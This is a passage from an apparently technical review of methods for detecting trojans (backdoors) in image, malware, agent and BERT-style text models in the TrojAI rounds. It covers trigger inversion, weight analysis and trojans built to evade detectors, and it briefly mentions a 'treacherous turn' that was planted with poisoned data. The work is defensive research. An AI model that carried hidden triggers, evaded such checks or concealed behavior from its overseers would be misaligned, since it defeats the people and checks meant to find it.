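Purdue's cross-entropy stayed below the first round's target of 0.3465 in all four rounds it entered. In June 2020, another detector outperformed Purdue's entry, with the round's best AUC of 0.97 on the holdout set. The best AUCs listed for the next three rounds were between 0.91 and 0.93. The tests were getting harder, with more architectures and kinds of trigger, so detectors probably had to improve to stay at that level.

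Indiana's August 2020 detector ranked models better than chance, but overconfidence gave it a cross-entropy nearly nine times that of always answering 0.5.

In the September 2022 round, however, SRI's trigger inversion reached an AUC of only 0.86, while linear weight classification, a form of weight analysis, reached 0.99 with a cross-entropy of 0.10. The linear method learned from the 288 published training models which individual weights best separated trojaned models from clean ones. The best competing entry had an AUC of 0.96.

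Other forms of weight analysis did less well in the same round. An SRI detector that summarized the weights in histograms scored 0.68. SRI raised this to 0.90 by running the models on candidate triggers and analyzing the gradients of their weights, but this loses much of the speed gained by not running the model.

The linear method's success fits how the evaluators made these models. They generally started from public pretrained networks, which suits weight analysis, and the round had only three architectures. The two object detection rounds were a harder test of this approach.

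### Objects that vanish, appear or move

An image classifier gives one answer for a whole picture. An object detector draws a box around each object it recognizes and gives each box a class and a confidence. This gives an attacker more to manipulate, and TrojAI used four effects:

- The model draws the right box but gives it the wrong class, for example labeling a roundabout in an aerial photograph as an airport.
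- The model fails to report an object, such as one zebra in a herd.
- The model reports an object that isn't there, for example by treating the trigger itself as a roundabout.
- The model reports the object in the wrong place.

Some triggers affected only the object they were on, while others affected every object of a class and could be in the background. The evaluators also added texture to some polygon triggers to make them harder to reconstruct, and in some real photographs a trigger could be mistaken for public art in the middle of a roundabout.

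These effects make the search much larger. A 300-by-300-pixel image contains about 2 billion possible rectangles. If the trojan might move a box, a naive search has to cover every possible position for both the trigger and the moved box, or about 4 × 10¹⁸ combinations for each target class. In TrojAI's round 10, in August 2022, detectors had ten minutes per model. Cheng and colleagues found that several existing scanners, adapted from image classification, took about 50 hours, or 300 times the limit.

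*Django* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) identified another problem with applying the older methods to object detectors. Those methods assume that the trigger affects every example equally, which isn't true for these models. Many of the same researchers then developed ODSCAN.

### How ODSCAN narrows the search

ODSCAN optimizes its trigger against all the candidate boxes an object detector generates, before the detector discards any, because discarding a box is an all-or-nothing step with no useful gradient. SSD, one of the architectures in the test, generates 8,732 candidate boxes for every 300-by-300 picture, then discards those with low confidence and those that duplicate a better box, leaving about eight on average.

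The candidate boxes also narrow down where a moved box could go. When Cheng and colleagues sampled 100 random regions of a picture, most already had a closely matching candidate box. Moving a roundabout therefore amounts to relabeling two existing boxes, the one at the old location from "roundabout" to "background" and the one at the new location from "background" to "roundabout". ODSCAN can treat all four effects as misclassification if it counts background as a class.

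ODSCAN also restricts its search to trigger positions on or near an existing object. The researchers argue that a trigger far from its target rarely works consistently across many scenes, unless the attacker poisons the model so heavily that simpler checks would expose it.

ODSCAN begins by pasting random patches near objects and recording which wrong classes the model's predictions shift toward. In a poisoned model, the source and target classes tend to be unusually close, and the small disturbance from a random patch can reveal this even though it won't activate the trojan. ODSCAN then searches for a trigger for each of the five most promising pairs of classes.

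At first, it tries to push all the candidate boxes near the object into the target class at once. Most of them are irrelevant and will never change, so this alone seldom produces a working trigger, but a few boxes start to show slightly higher confidence in the target class. ODSCAN then minimizes

Σ*ᵢ* *b*ᵢ · *c*ᵢ · *L*ᵢ

where *L*ᵢ is the classification loss for box *i*, *c*ᵢ is the box's current confidence in the target class, and *b*ᵢ is 1 for boxes that should change and −1 for the others. Multiplying by *c*ᵢ concentrates the search on boxes that are already responding. In one of the researchers' examples, 20 passes over the data without this factor lowered the loss only a little. It dropped rapidly once they added the factor for the last ten.

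Some of these trojans respond only to a precise shape, and the ordinary mask tends to spread into a blur that misses it. ODSCAN therefore adds a second mask, a polygon defined by eight adjustable numbers, inside a square that is typically 5 to 10 percent of the picture's width. It replaces the polygon's hard edges with a smooth function so that the optimizer can still move them.

Finally, ODSCAN checks whether the trigger it found is real. The success rate alone can't settle this, because adversarial patches on clean object detectors can succeed more than half the time, while an imperfect reconstruction of a real trigger may succeed only 50 to 70 percent of the time. Real triggers produce higher confidence in the target class, so ODSCAN requires a confidence of at least 0.8 as well as a success rate of at least 60 percent. The confidence check improved accuracy by more than 8 percent in a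 test on 24 models.

A complete scan in the second object detection round averaged 430.8 seconds. Cheng and colleagues have released the code, which can save the reconstructed trigger for a person to inspect, whereas a weight classifier outputs only a probability.

Cheng and colleagues report that on 594 models, 304 clean and 290 trojaned, ODSCAN had an accuracy of 0.94 and the older methods reached 0.61. The older methods mostly failed by missing trojans. The four trigger inversion baselines flagged 18 to 35 percent of the trojaned models, while ODSCAN flagged 95 percent and raised false alarms on 6 percent of the clean ones.

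ODSCAN's reported accuracy of 0.94 probably covers only the 265 training models, rather than all 594 models in the two rounds. The published percentages for each architecture and dataset work out to 251 correct calls out of 265. The training models' answers were public while the researchers were developing ODSCAN, so the leaderboard results on the 329 hidden test models are stronger evidence.

### Why the weight classifier collapsed

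Round 10 used two architectures, one collection of everyday photographs and two effects, misclassified and missing objects. Round 13, in February 2023, had several datasets, including synthetic signs and aerial photographs, three architectures and all four effects. The AUCs on the two rounds were:

| Detector | Round 10 | Round 13 |
|---|---:|---:|
| ODSCAN | 0.951 | 0.926 |
| Linear weight classification | 0.96 | 0.52 |
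| Weight statistics (International Computer Science Institute) | – | 0.75 |
| Weight histograms (SRI) | 0.88 | – |
| Weight gradients on candidate triggers (SRI) | – | 0.51 |
| Misclassification patterns on candidate triggers (SRI) | – | 0.76 |

Linear weight classification did slightly better than ODSCAN in round 10 but little better than guessing in round 13. Its cross-entropy rose from 0.26 to 1.14, so it often assigned high probability to the wrong answer. All seven versions tested, each preparing the weights differently, scored between 0.90 and 0.96 in round 10 and between 0.51 and 0.56 in round 13, so an unlucky choice of settings probably doesn't explain the drop.

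Subtracting the weights of a reference model before classification raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.96 in round 10 but lowered it slightly, from 0.55 to 0.52, in round 13. A common reference helps when the models differ from it in similar ways, and the models in round 13 were much more varied. This suggests that the classifier had relied on that similarity in round 10.

Round 13 also provided fewer training examples of each kind of model. Round 10 had 36 trojaned and 36 clean models for each architecture. Judging from the percentages that Cheng and colleagues published, round 13 had only seven trojaned and eight clean SSD models trained on aerial photographs. A classifier would have had to learn four trojan effects from those seven, or generalize from models with different architectures and tasks. Because the variety and number of examples changed together, comparing the two rounds can't separate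 their effects.

More elaborate weight analysis recovered some of the loss. The International Computer Science Institute's detector reached 0.75 by computing many statistics for each model, but it took about 34 hours for the round, close to the evaluation server's usual 36-hour limit. SRI got its best result by testing how candidate triggers changed the model's answers, then training a classifier on the pattern of errors.

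Cheng and colleagues attribute the contrast to the other participants' use of trained classifiers. They compare the best rival AUC in round 10, 0.963, with the best in round 13, 0.763, and suspect that the round 10 leader combined a trained classifier with trigger inversion. Reese and colleagues instead identify that leader as a customized version of ODSCAN from the same Purdue group. If so, the two scores come from unrelated detectors. The linear classifier is better evidence because the same method was used in both rounds.

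Trained detectors can fail even when their training and test models come from the same process, as the linear classifier did in round 13. It needed enough examples of each combination of architecture, task and trojan, and 121 models didn't provide them. A buyer would usually have fewer models, and wouldn't know which combinations an attacker might use. The classifier's 0.96 in round 10 is a fair measure only of how well it finds trojans like those that appeared many times in its training models.

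ODSCAN doesn't need a collection of labeled models, but it relies on its developers' assumptions about triggers, such as that they are small patches near the object they affect. The researchers tested some triggers that departed from its polygon shapes, including a hollow circle and a miniature traffic sign, and ODSCAN reconstructed all of them closely. However, they gave it the correct target class in those tests, so the results show that it can reproduce such a trigger when it is given that class, which a buyer's scan would also have to find.

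## Malware classifiers and navigation agents: analyzing the weights

TrojAI's cybersecurity and reinforcement-learning rounds used models that take inputs such as a description of a PDF file or a robot's sensor readings. It is harder to make assumptions about what a trigger looks like in these inputs. Many of the networks were small, and weight analysis often did very well on them.

### Classifiers for files and network traffic

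In the first cybersecurity round, in December 2022, the models classified PDF files as malicious or harmless. Their input was a list of 135 numbers describing the file, such as its page count and number of JavaScript objects. The networks had two to seven layers, and their training data came from 9,000 harmless and 10,982 malicious files. The Android round of November 2023 was similar, with inputs such as the permissions an app requests.

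Two rounds in early 2024 used network traffic. The evaluators arranged the first 784 bytes of each connection as a 28-by-28 grayscale image and trained image classifiers to tell ordinary traffic from the control traffic of a botnet, a group of hijacked computers. For the March round, they randomized the addresses in each packet so that the classifiers couldn't memorize them. In August 2024, the models took the raw bytes of Windows malware as input and identified the packer, the tool used to compress or disguise the program.

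Clean-label poisoning trained the PDF, Android and network-traffic models to associate the trigger with harmless inputs, so an attacker could add it to malware to evade detection. The evaluators allowed only changes that a real file or connection could contain.

They also tried existing detectors on the Android models to make sure the round would be difficult. According to Reese and colleagues, the best detector had an AUC of 0.87 overall but only 0.62 on models poisoned with one of the evaluators' methods.

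### Agents with a reversed goal

Reinforcement learning trains a network, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent receives an observation and chooses an action. The training algorithm adjusts the agent's weights to make actions that lead to a higher reward more likely.

In TrojAI's LavaWorld round of July 2023, the agent had to cross a grid divided by a line of lava with one safe gap. It could see only the 7-by-7 block of squares in front of it. The agent received a reward of 1 − 0.9*t*/*T* for reaching the goal at step *t*, out of a maximum of *T*, so faster routes earned more. When the trigger was present during training, the evaluators instead rewarded the agent for entering the lava.

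The LavaWorld trigger changed the numbers that made up the agent's observation. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker probably couldn't tamper with the signal between an agent's sensor and its network. The next round, in August 2023, therefore scattered the lava at random and used a cross of five lava squares as the trigger. Once the agent had seen the cross, the altered reward applied until the attempt ended.

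Two rounds in late 2024 had more complicated tasks. In one, the agent had to remember an object from the first room to choose the right corridor later, and the trigger was a pattern of wall colors. In the other, a simulated wheeled vehicle drove toward a target and avoided an obstacle while other objects wandered around it. If those objects moved in formation, for example by flanking the vehicle, a trojaned agent pursued the obstacle.

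The evaluators also looked for what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a treacherous turn, in which an AI system conceals unwanted behavior until its overseers can no longer stop it. They built simple environments that rewarded such a turn. No agent developed one through ordinary training, but the evaluators could easily plant similar behavior with poisoned data.

### An outlier in the last layer

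The simplest form of weight analysis uses only a classifier's last layer. Fields, Samragh and colleagues at the University of California San Diego developed it in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021).

The last layer gives class *i* a score of *W*ᵢ·*z*. Here *z* is a list of features from the earlier layers, *W*ᵢ is that class's row of weights, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. In most architectures, the features can't be negative. For each training picture, the training algorithm changes every row by

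Δ*W*ᵢ = η(*y*ᵢ − *ŷ*ᵢ)*z*

where η is a small step size, *y*ᵢ is 1 for the labeled class and 0 for the others, and *ŷ*ᵢ is the probability that the network gave to class *i*. The bracket is positive only for the labeled class, so each row gains multiples of the features of its own class and loses multiples of the features of other classes.

Poisoned pictures come from every class but carry the target class's label. The target row therefore gains multiples of features from the whole dataset, and its average weight should end up unusually high. To check for this, the test averages each row and computes

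*Q* = (largest average − second largest) / (largest average − smallest)

Suppose the averages for eight classes range from −0.010 to 0.004 and the second largest is −0.005. *Q* is then 0.009/0.014, or 0.64. The standard cutoff for an outlier among eight values is 0.468 at 90 percent confidence, so the test flags the model. The test doesn't require images or a collection of other models.

Fields and colleagues tried it on 502 clean and 174 trojaned image classifiers from TrojAI. With a threshold of 0.38, it missed 2 percent of the models with polygon triggers and raised false alarms on 3.8 percent of the clean ones. For color-filter triggers, the paper's text gives a miss rate of 2 percent at a false-alarm rate of 9 percent, but its table of error rates gives a miss rate of 16.3 percent at the same false-alarm rate. The researchers chose the thresholds using the models they were testing, so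 a buyer would probably get somewhat worse results.

The test failed on one trojaned network that estimated people's ages, because the target row's average started so low that it didn't stand out even after rising. An attacker can also hide the signal by penalizing it during training. When Fields and colleagues tried this, accuracy on clean pictures fell from 97.6 to 95.8 percent, and the target row developed an odd cluster of slightly negative weights that was easy to see on a plot.

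The reasoning also depends on the trigger working on pictures from every class, which wasn't true of TrojAI's class-conditional triggers. It can't help with a malware classifier that has one row for "malicious" and one for "harmless", because with only two averages, the second largest is also the smallest, so *Q* is always 1.

### Statistics from every layer

The International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) used a more general method that works on almost any network:

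1. For each layer, compute simple statistics of the weights, such as the minimum, maximum, mean, median and standard deviation. Do this for the whole layer and, where useful, for separate parts of it.
2. Compute norms, which measure the overall size of the weights. The Frobenius norm, for example, is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.
3. Arrange the layer's weights as a matrix and compute its singular values.
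4. Combine these numbers into one list per model. Train a second classifier, such as a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote), on the lists of models known to be clean or trojaned.
5. Compute the same list for the suspect model and use the classifier to estimate the probability that it is trojaned.

A weight matrix turns one list of numbers into another and stretches some combinations of inputs more than others. Its singular values, written σ₁, σ₂ and so on from largest to smallest, are the amounts of stretch in independent directions. ICSI also used the stable rank, (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)/σ₁², which indicates whether one direction dominates. The stable rank is 3 for three equal singular values but only 1.02 for values of 10, 1 and 1. A trojan that made a layer respond very strongly to one pattern might change measures like this.

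Such intuitions aren't always reliable. A trojaned network has to react strongly to a small trigger, so one might expect its weights to be larger. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested this on TrojAI's September 2022 image classifiers in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*. The average norms of clean and trojaned models overlapped so much that classifying models by them was no better than guessing. A random forest that used the norm of each set of weights separately was right 64 percent of the time, though the researchers had no good explanation for why these norms were informative.

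### Linear weight classification

Huster and colleagues then tried a simpler approach, using the individual weights as inputs to a logistic classifier. It estimates the probability that a model is trojaned as

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*v*·*w* + *b*))

where *w* is the list of the model's weights, *v* is a list of coefficients of the same length, and *b* is a constant. If *v*·*w* + *b* is 0, the probability is 0.5, and if it is 2, the probability is 0.88. Training picks the *v* and *b* that minimize the cross-entropy on models already known to be clean or trojaned. The method works only if a weighted sum of the parameters is enough to separate the two kinds of model, which is a surprisingly simple rule for something as complicated as a neural network.

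Many networks have tens or hundreds of millions of weights, so the researchers first reduced the number to analyze. They kept the 25 blocks of weights that best separated trojaned from clean models when used alone. Within those blocks, they computed an AUC for each weight and kept the 1,000 weights whose AUCs were furthest from 0.5. Where all the models had started from the same public model, they subtracted that model's weights. They also divided each block by its standard deviation to put the blocks on a common scale.

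Picking so few weights from so many is risky when there are few models to learn from. With 50 trojaned and 50 clean models, a weight unrelated to the trojan has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of an AUC above 0.73 or below 0.27. But in a network with ten million such weights, hundreds would fall outside that range by chance. This helps explain why the method generally needed about 50 training models.

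### Why the order of neurons matters

Someone can reorder the neurons within a layer without changing what the network does. Take a tiny network with one input *x* and two hidden neurons, whose output is

5·φ(2*x*) + 3·φ(−*x*)

where φ is the layer's nonlinear function. The weights into the neurons are (2, −1), and the weights out of them are (5, 3). Swapping the neurons gives 3·φ(−*x*) + 5·φ(2*x*), which is the same function, but the lists are now (−1, 2) and (3, 5). A layer of ten neurons has more than 3.6 million possible orders.

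This is a serious problem for a classifier that gives each position in the list its own coefficient. Fine-tuned copies of one model mostly keep their neurons in the same places, so the thousandth weight means roughly the same thing in each. This isn't true of networks trained from scratch.

Huster and colleagues dealt with this by sorting the weights in each block from smallest to largest. Both versions of the tiny network then become (−1, 2) and (3, 5). Whatever the order of the neurons, the first position always holds the block's smallest weight and the middle position holds the median. Sorting discards information about which weights belong together, but none of the more elaborate ways of aligning networks that the researchers tried was reliably better.

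They tested sorting on networks from the Trojan Detection Challenge 2022, a public competition independent of TrojAI, and on TrojAI's September 2022 image classifiers. The AUCs were:

| Models | Unsorted | Sorted |
|---|---:|---:|
| Challenge: handwritten digits | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Challenge: German traffic signs | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Challenge: photographs, 10 classes | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Challenge: photographs, 100 classes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
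| TrojAI: MobileNet | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| TrojAI: ResNet | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| TrojAI: Vision Transformer | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Huster and colleagues attribute the difference to the networks' starting weights. The challenge networks started from random weights, while the TrojAI networks started from shared pretrained models, so sorting the TrojAI weights discarded useful information about their positions. It is uncertain how much sorting hurts detection, though, because the method's AUC on TrojAI's hidden test models for that round was 0.99 with or without it.

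The researchers also trained 400 small clothing classifiers from scratch with two kinds of trigger. With sorting, 20 training models were enough for an AUC above 0.95. Training the detector on one kind of trigger and testing it on the other gave AUCs between 0.83 and 1.00, so it can find some triggers that weren't in its training models, at least when the networks are otherwise alike. But it failed on TrojAI's more varied second object detection round.

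### Trojans designed to evade detection

*The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) tested whether detectors would still work if trojans were deliberately hard to find. The organizers made 3,000 networks for the main detection contest, half of them with trojans, and trained that half to resemble clean networks. Three well-known detectors had AUCs between 0.63 and 0.74. The winning entry scored 0.9998, using simple summary statistics of each layer's weights for most of the networks.

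In the final round, the organizers used a contestant's method of hiding trojans to make a new set of digit classifiers. Two of the standard detectors dropped to chance, and Neural Cleanse, the smallest-patch search, scored 0.60. Two teams still reached 1.00. One of them, from Indiana University, fed the raw weights into a network designed to classify time series, such as sensor recordings. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that a trojan that evades the known detectors may still be easy to detect with a new one.

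The contestants had important advantages over a buyer. In the detection contest, they could learn from 1,000 labeled networks made with the same attacks as the test networks. The organizers made the trojaned networks by giving clean networks further training. If the clean networks in the test hadn't had similar further training, some detectors may have picked up traces of the extra training rather than of a trojan.

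### Scores on the malware and agent rounds

The table gives the AUC and cross-entropy for the main weight-analysis entries. The last column shows the best competing leaderboard entry, which Huster and colleagues list only for the agent rounds.

| Round | ICSI | Linear classification | SRI | Best competing entry |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PDF malware | 0.99 / 0.15 | – | 0.91 / 0.39 | – |
| Second malware round | 0.99 / 0.11 | – | – | – |
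| Third malware round | 0.72 / 0.97 | – | – | – |
| LavaWorld | 0.99 / 0.09 | 1.00 / 0.08 | 0.98 / 0.20 | 1.00 / 0.07 |
| Randomized LavaWorld | 0.95 / 0.23 | 0.89 / 0.69 | – | 1.00 / 0.06 |

On the PDF classifiers, ICSI's detector was nearly perfect after training on the 120 labeled models that NIST had published. It took about ten minutes for the whole round, or roughly five seconds per test model. SRI did worse on the same round with several methods. Histograms of the weights gave an AUC of 0.67, and a network that learned directly from the raw weights reached 0.80. SRI designed that network so that the order of neurons wouldn't affect its output, but it needed too much memory for larger models. The weight-gradient method that SRI also used on image classifiers reached 0.91.

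Almost every method worked on LavaWorld. Randomized LavaWorld was harder for weight analysis. Linear classification ranked most pairs of models correctly, but its cross-entropy was 0.69, the same as giving every model a probability of 0.5. The best entry got almost everything right, so it was possible to tell the models apart. Huster and colleagues point out that competing teams generally tailored their methods to each round, while linear classification stayed the same throughout.

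Sorting the weights did not improve linear classification of these agents, although it should have helped because they started from random weights. Classification scored 1.00 on LavaWorld with or without sorting, and on Randomized LavaWorld it scored 0.87 with sorting and 0.89 without. Sorting may not have helped because some weights keep their position in any network. For example, the constants added to the final scores always belong to the same actions.

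In the third malware round, ICSI's AUC of 0.72 was well above chance, but its cross-entropy of 0.97 was worse than that of always answering 0.5, so the detector was often confidently wrong. Reese and colleagues list the score without explaining it. If the rounds are in date order, the second malware round used Android apps and the third was the network-traffic round of February 2024. That round had only 48 training models, compared with 120 for each of the other two. Its classifiers, which NIST lists as ResNet18 and ResNet34 models, were also much larger, averaging about 61 megabytes each, more than 300 times the size of a PDF classifier. Chance could explain part of the drop from 0.99 to 0.72, since there were only 48 test models, but probably not all of it.

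### Model size, reference models and proof

ICSI also tested the effect of model size while keeping the dataset and the kind of trigger fixed, and found that detection got worse as the models got larger. Reese and colleagues attribute this to spare capacity. A small network with a hard task needs most of its weights for that task, so adding a trojan requires large, conspicuous changes. A large network with an easy task has many weights it barely needs, and many tiny changes to them can add up to a strong response to the trigger. Huster and colleagues saw a similar pattern on question answering, where their classifier did better on two simpler language models than on the more complex RoBERTa. They suggest that developers avoid models much larger than a task requires.

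Reese and colleagues consider the trend in ICSI's comparison plausible but caution that other factors confound it. Larger models yield more statistics, and a classifier with more inputs needs more training examples to avoid overfitting, so some of the decline could come from having too few examples. The architectures also differed in ways other than size, and trojans may be easier to detect in ResNet-style networks than in VGG-style ones, another family of image classifiers.

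Model size alone is a poor predictor of how well weight analysis works across TrojAI's rounds. The September 2022 image classifiers averaged about 145 megabytes, and linear classification scored 0.99 on them. The August 2023 question-answering models averaged about 570 megabytes, and ICSI scored 0.95 on them. Both sets are larger than the network-traffic models, but their models started from public pretrained models, and each set had at least 120 training examples. A shared starting point and enough examples seem to have mattered more than size, at least up to that size.

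As with the object detectors, the need for labeled examples is probably the biggest obstacle for a buyer. A company could train its own set of clean and trojaned models if the network is small, but this quickly gets expensive as networks grow. Ordinary compression, which developers use to make models smaller and faster, can also change the weights in ways that look like a trojan or hide one.

Even a correct answer may be hard to act on, because a buyer who has only a probability, and not the trigger, has nothing to show a supplier who denies that the model is trojaned. Reese and colleagues suggest using weight analysis to screen many models quickly and then running trigger inversion on the ones it flags. This would save a lot of computing, but a trojaned model that passed the screening would never reach the more thorough test.

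## Text classifiers and question answering: searching over words

TrojAI switched from images to text in March 2021. It ran five text rounds in a row, ending in January 2022, and a sixth in August 2023. The triggers were words and phrases instead of polygons and color filters.

### Three tasks and their triggers

The March and April 2021 rounds used sentiment classifiers for Amazon and IMDB reviews. The May 2021 task was named entity recognition, or labeling the words that name things such as people and organizations. In the September 2021 and August 2023 rounds, the models answered questions by marking the answer in a supplied passage. Huster and colleagues describe the January 2022 round as a mix of the three earlier tasks, although the name of its dataset, nlp-summary-jan2022, suggests text summarization.

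The evaluators used public language models such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, and the related models RoBERTa, DistilBERT and Electra. The named-entity models and the first round of question-answering models averaged 300 megabytes or more. The sentiment models averaged 13 to 19 megabytes, so those files probably contained only a small classifier to attach to a public language model.

*Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) counts nine poisoning setups in the rounds from April to September 2021. A trigger could be a single character, a word or a short phrase. It could change the answer for inputs of every class or only one, and it could work anywhere in the text or only in a certain place, such as the first half of a review, or the question but not the passage.

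Reese and colleagues explain that the evaluators made some phrases by combining unrelated words and borrowed others from common idioms. An idiom is harder for a reader to notice than a nonsense phrase, but users are more likely to type one and set off the trojan by accident. The evaluators didn't try any text equivalent of the color filter, such as a change in the style of the whole input.

### Why image methods fail on text

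A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. BERT's dictionary has 30,522 tokens. The model uses a table to replace each token with a list of numbers called an embedding, and all later calculations use the embeddings.

A detector can make a pixel slightly redder, but it can't make "river" slightly more like "copper" because words are discrete. Gradients also can't pass through the lookup table that converts tokens to vectors, since choosing a row isn't differentiable. A detector can try every single token but not every phrase, because three BERT tokens already allow about 28 trillion combinations.

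A detector could skip the lookup and adjust the embedding directly, since it is a list of numbers, but the result usually lies between the embeddings of real tokens. The model was not trained on such inputs, so its behavior on them is largely arbitrary. Shen and colleagues found that this kind of search easily changes the answers of clean models as well as trojaned ones, which leads to many false alarms.

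### PICCOLO: finding suspicious words

The Purdue and Massachusetts team behind K-Arm developed a text detector called PICCOLO. It works in three stages:

1. PICCOLO converts the model so that it accepts probabilities instead of words. Each word becomes a list with one entry for every word in the vocabulary, and the entries add up to 1. Matrix multiplications replace the splitting into tokens. An ordinary word has a 1 in its own position and 0 everywhere else, so on normal text the converted model gives the same answers as the original.
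2. PICCOLO inserts an unknown word into sample sentences and adjusts its probabilities along their gradients until the model misclassifies the sentences. The words with the highest probabilities become suspects.
3. PICCOLO tests whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of the suspects. It checks how the model's internal representation of a sentence encodes the presence of the word, and whether the final classifier relies on that encoding. If so, PICCOLO flags the model.

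The third stage is necessary because the trigger's length is unknown and PICCOLO isn't designed to reconstruct the trigger exactly. Suppose the trigger is "copper umbrella Tuesday" and the search finds only "umbrella". That word alone may change few of the model's answers, so a test of its success rate would miss the trojan. But a model trained on the full phrase has probably become sensitive to each of its words, and the third stage can detect that sensitivity.

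Reese and colleagues report an AUC of about 0.9 on 3,839 models, 1,907 of them clean and 1,932 trojaned. The models came from three TrojAI text rounds and two published attacks that don't use a fixed phrase. PICCOLO ranked first in the April and May 2021 rounds.

### DBS: from a mix of words to one word

Shen and colleagues, also mostly at Purdue, developed a detector called DBS that tries to find the actual tokens of the trigger. It starts with a weighted mix of every embedding in the dictionary:

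*v* = α₁*e*₁ + α₂*e*₂ + … + α₃₀₅₂₂*e*₃₀₅₂₂

Here *e*₁ is the embedding of the first token and α₁ is its weight. The weights can't be negative and add up to 1. DBS computes them from adjustable scores *w* with a function called softmax:

αᵢ = exp(*w*ᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ exp(*w*ⱼ/λ)

The number λ is called the temperature. Take an invented vocabulary of three words, "copper", "river" and "Tuesday", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The scores stay the same in every row of this table, and only the temperature changes:

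| Temperature | copper | river | Tuesday |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 0.25 | 98.2% | 1.8% | 0.03% |

At a temperature of 2, the mix is a blend that matches no word. At 0.25, it is almost purely "copper".

If DBS started at a low temperature, the mix would barely respond to small changes in the scores until another word suddenly replaced the current one. The gradients would therefore give little guidance, and the search would tend to get stuck on a real word that doesn't activate the trojan. A high temperature makes the search smooth, but the search may then end on a meaningless blend of words.

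DBS therefore starts at a high temperature and gradually lowers it. At regular intervals, it checks the loss, which measures how far the model is from giving the target answer on the sample sentences. If the loss is small enough, DBS halves the temperature and continues from the same scores. Otherwise, it multiplies the temperature by 5, up to a maximum of 2, and adds random noise to the scores so that the search takes a different path. For example, if the loss is too large at a temperature of 0.25, DBS raises the temperature to 1.25.

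Poisoned training pushes the loss for the real trigger close to zero, so a word with a large loss is not the trigger. Most optimization problems offer no comparable way to tell whether a better solution exists elsewhere.

DBS searches for ten tokens at once and repeats the search for each possible target label. It flags the model if the lowest loss is below a threshold, which Shen and colleagues set using a quarter of the training models. Named entity recognition has many pairs of original and target labels, so they tried each pair briefly and continued with the best two. Models that write free text have no short list of labels. BAIT, a later detector for these models, searches for the planted response instead of the trigger.

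Some words, such as "terrible" in a review, should make even a clean sentiment classifier's answer more negative. DBS therefore uses a second, clean classifier during its search to make sure that the candidate words are neutral. A buyer using this method would need a trusted model for the same task.

To see which parts of the method mattered, Shen and colleagues removed them one at a time and tested DBS on 40 models per task. The full version classified 92.5 to 97.5 percent of the models correctly. When DBS did not lower the temperature, accuracy fell to between 60 and 62.5 percent, and over 40 percent of the alarms were false. When it lowered the temperature but never raised it again, accuracy was 85 to 90 percent, and it missed 20 to 30 percent of the trojaned models.

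### How DBS compared with other searches

The main evaluation used 1,584 models from three rounds. Shen and colleagues compared DBS with four methods. UAT repeatedly replaces tokens according to an estimate from the gradients, ASCC also optimizes a mix of words, and the genetic algorithm mutates and recombines candidate phrases. These three came from research on adversarial examples. The fourth, T-Miner, trains a text generator to produce triggers. The accuracies on the test sets were:

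| Round | DBS | UAT | Genetic algorithm | ASCC | T-Miner |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sentiment, April 2021 | 0.954 | 0.854 | 0.798 | 0.766 | 0.520 |
| Named entities, May 2021 | 0.916 | 0.897 | 0.638 | 0.686 | – |
| Question answering, September 2021 | 0.905 | 0.783 | 0.667 | 0.695 | – |

DBS's largest margins were 12.2 percentage points over UAT, 23.0 over ASCC, 27.8 over the genetic algorithm and 43.4 over T-Miner. UAT came within two points of DBS on named entities, so the advantage depended on the task. The researchers tested the genetic algorithm and T-Miner on fewer models because both were slow. DBS took about 200 seconds for a sentiment model and 530 to 600 seconds for the others, while the genetic algorithm took six to nine times as long.

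On question answering, DBS's accuracy was 97.5 percent on the training models and seven points lower on the test models. The accuracy of the three competing methods also fell, by 10 to 11 points, so the test models were probably harder.

Shen and colleagues then tested DBS on three published attacks designed to be less obvious, using 20 trojaned and 20 clean models for each. Its accuracy was 95 percent when the trigger was a sentence structure and 100 percent when it was a pattern of synonyms. The third attack trains the model to ignore parts of the trigger phrase, so a partly correct guess gets no response. Accuracy on it was 87.5 percent, but with a loss threshold of 1 instead of the 0.3 used for the other two. A buyer wouldn't know which attack to expect, so a single threshold would probably do worse on at least one of them.

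An attacker who knows about DBS can also stop training the trojan before its loss gets close to zero. In a small test, DBS was still right 80 to 85 percent of the time when the triggers worked about 80 percent of the time. When the researchers weakened the trojans further, DBS's accuracy fell to 55 to 65 percent, but the triggers then worked only 43 to 53 percent of the time. The researchers consider such an attack ineffective, though a trigger that works half the time may be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly.

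### Scores on the text rounds

The table gives the AUC and cross-entropy for the two trigger inversion teams that entered all five earlier text rounds, and the best AUC that Reese and colleagues or Huster and colleagues list for each round.

| Round | Training models | Purdue | Indiana University | Best AUC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sentiment, March 2021 | 1,656 | 0.94 / 0.33 | 0.95 / 0.31 | 0.95 |
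| Sentiment, April 2021 | 48 | 0.94 / 0.26 | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Named entities, May 2021 | 192 | 0.92 / 0.30 | 0.83 / 0.51 | 0.92 |
| Question answering, September 2021 | 120 | 0.92 / 0.31 | 0.84 / 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Mixed tasks, January 2022 | 210 | 0.92 / 0.33 | 0.75 / 0.59 | 0.92 |
| Question answering, August 2023 | 120 | – | – | 0.99 |

Purdue's scores are about the same as on the early image rounds, so its methods largely overcame the problem of discrete words. Its scores also held steady in April 2021, when the evaluators provided far fewer training models. Indiana's AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.79 in that round, and its detector had probably relied more on labeled examples.

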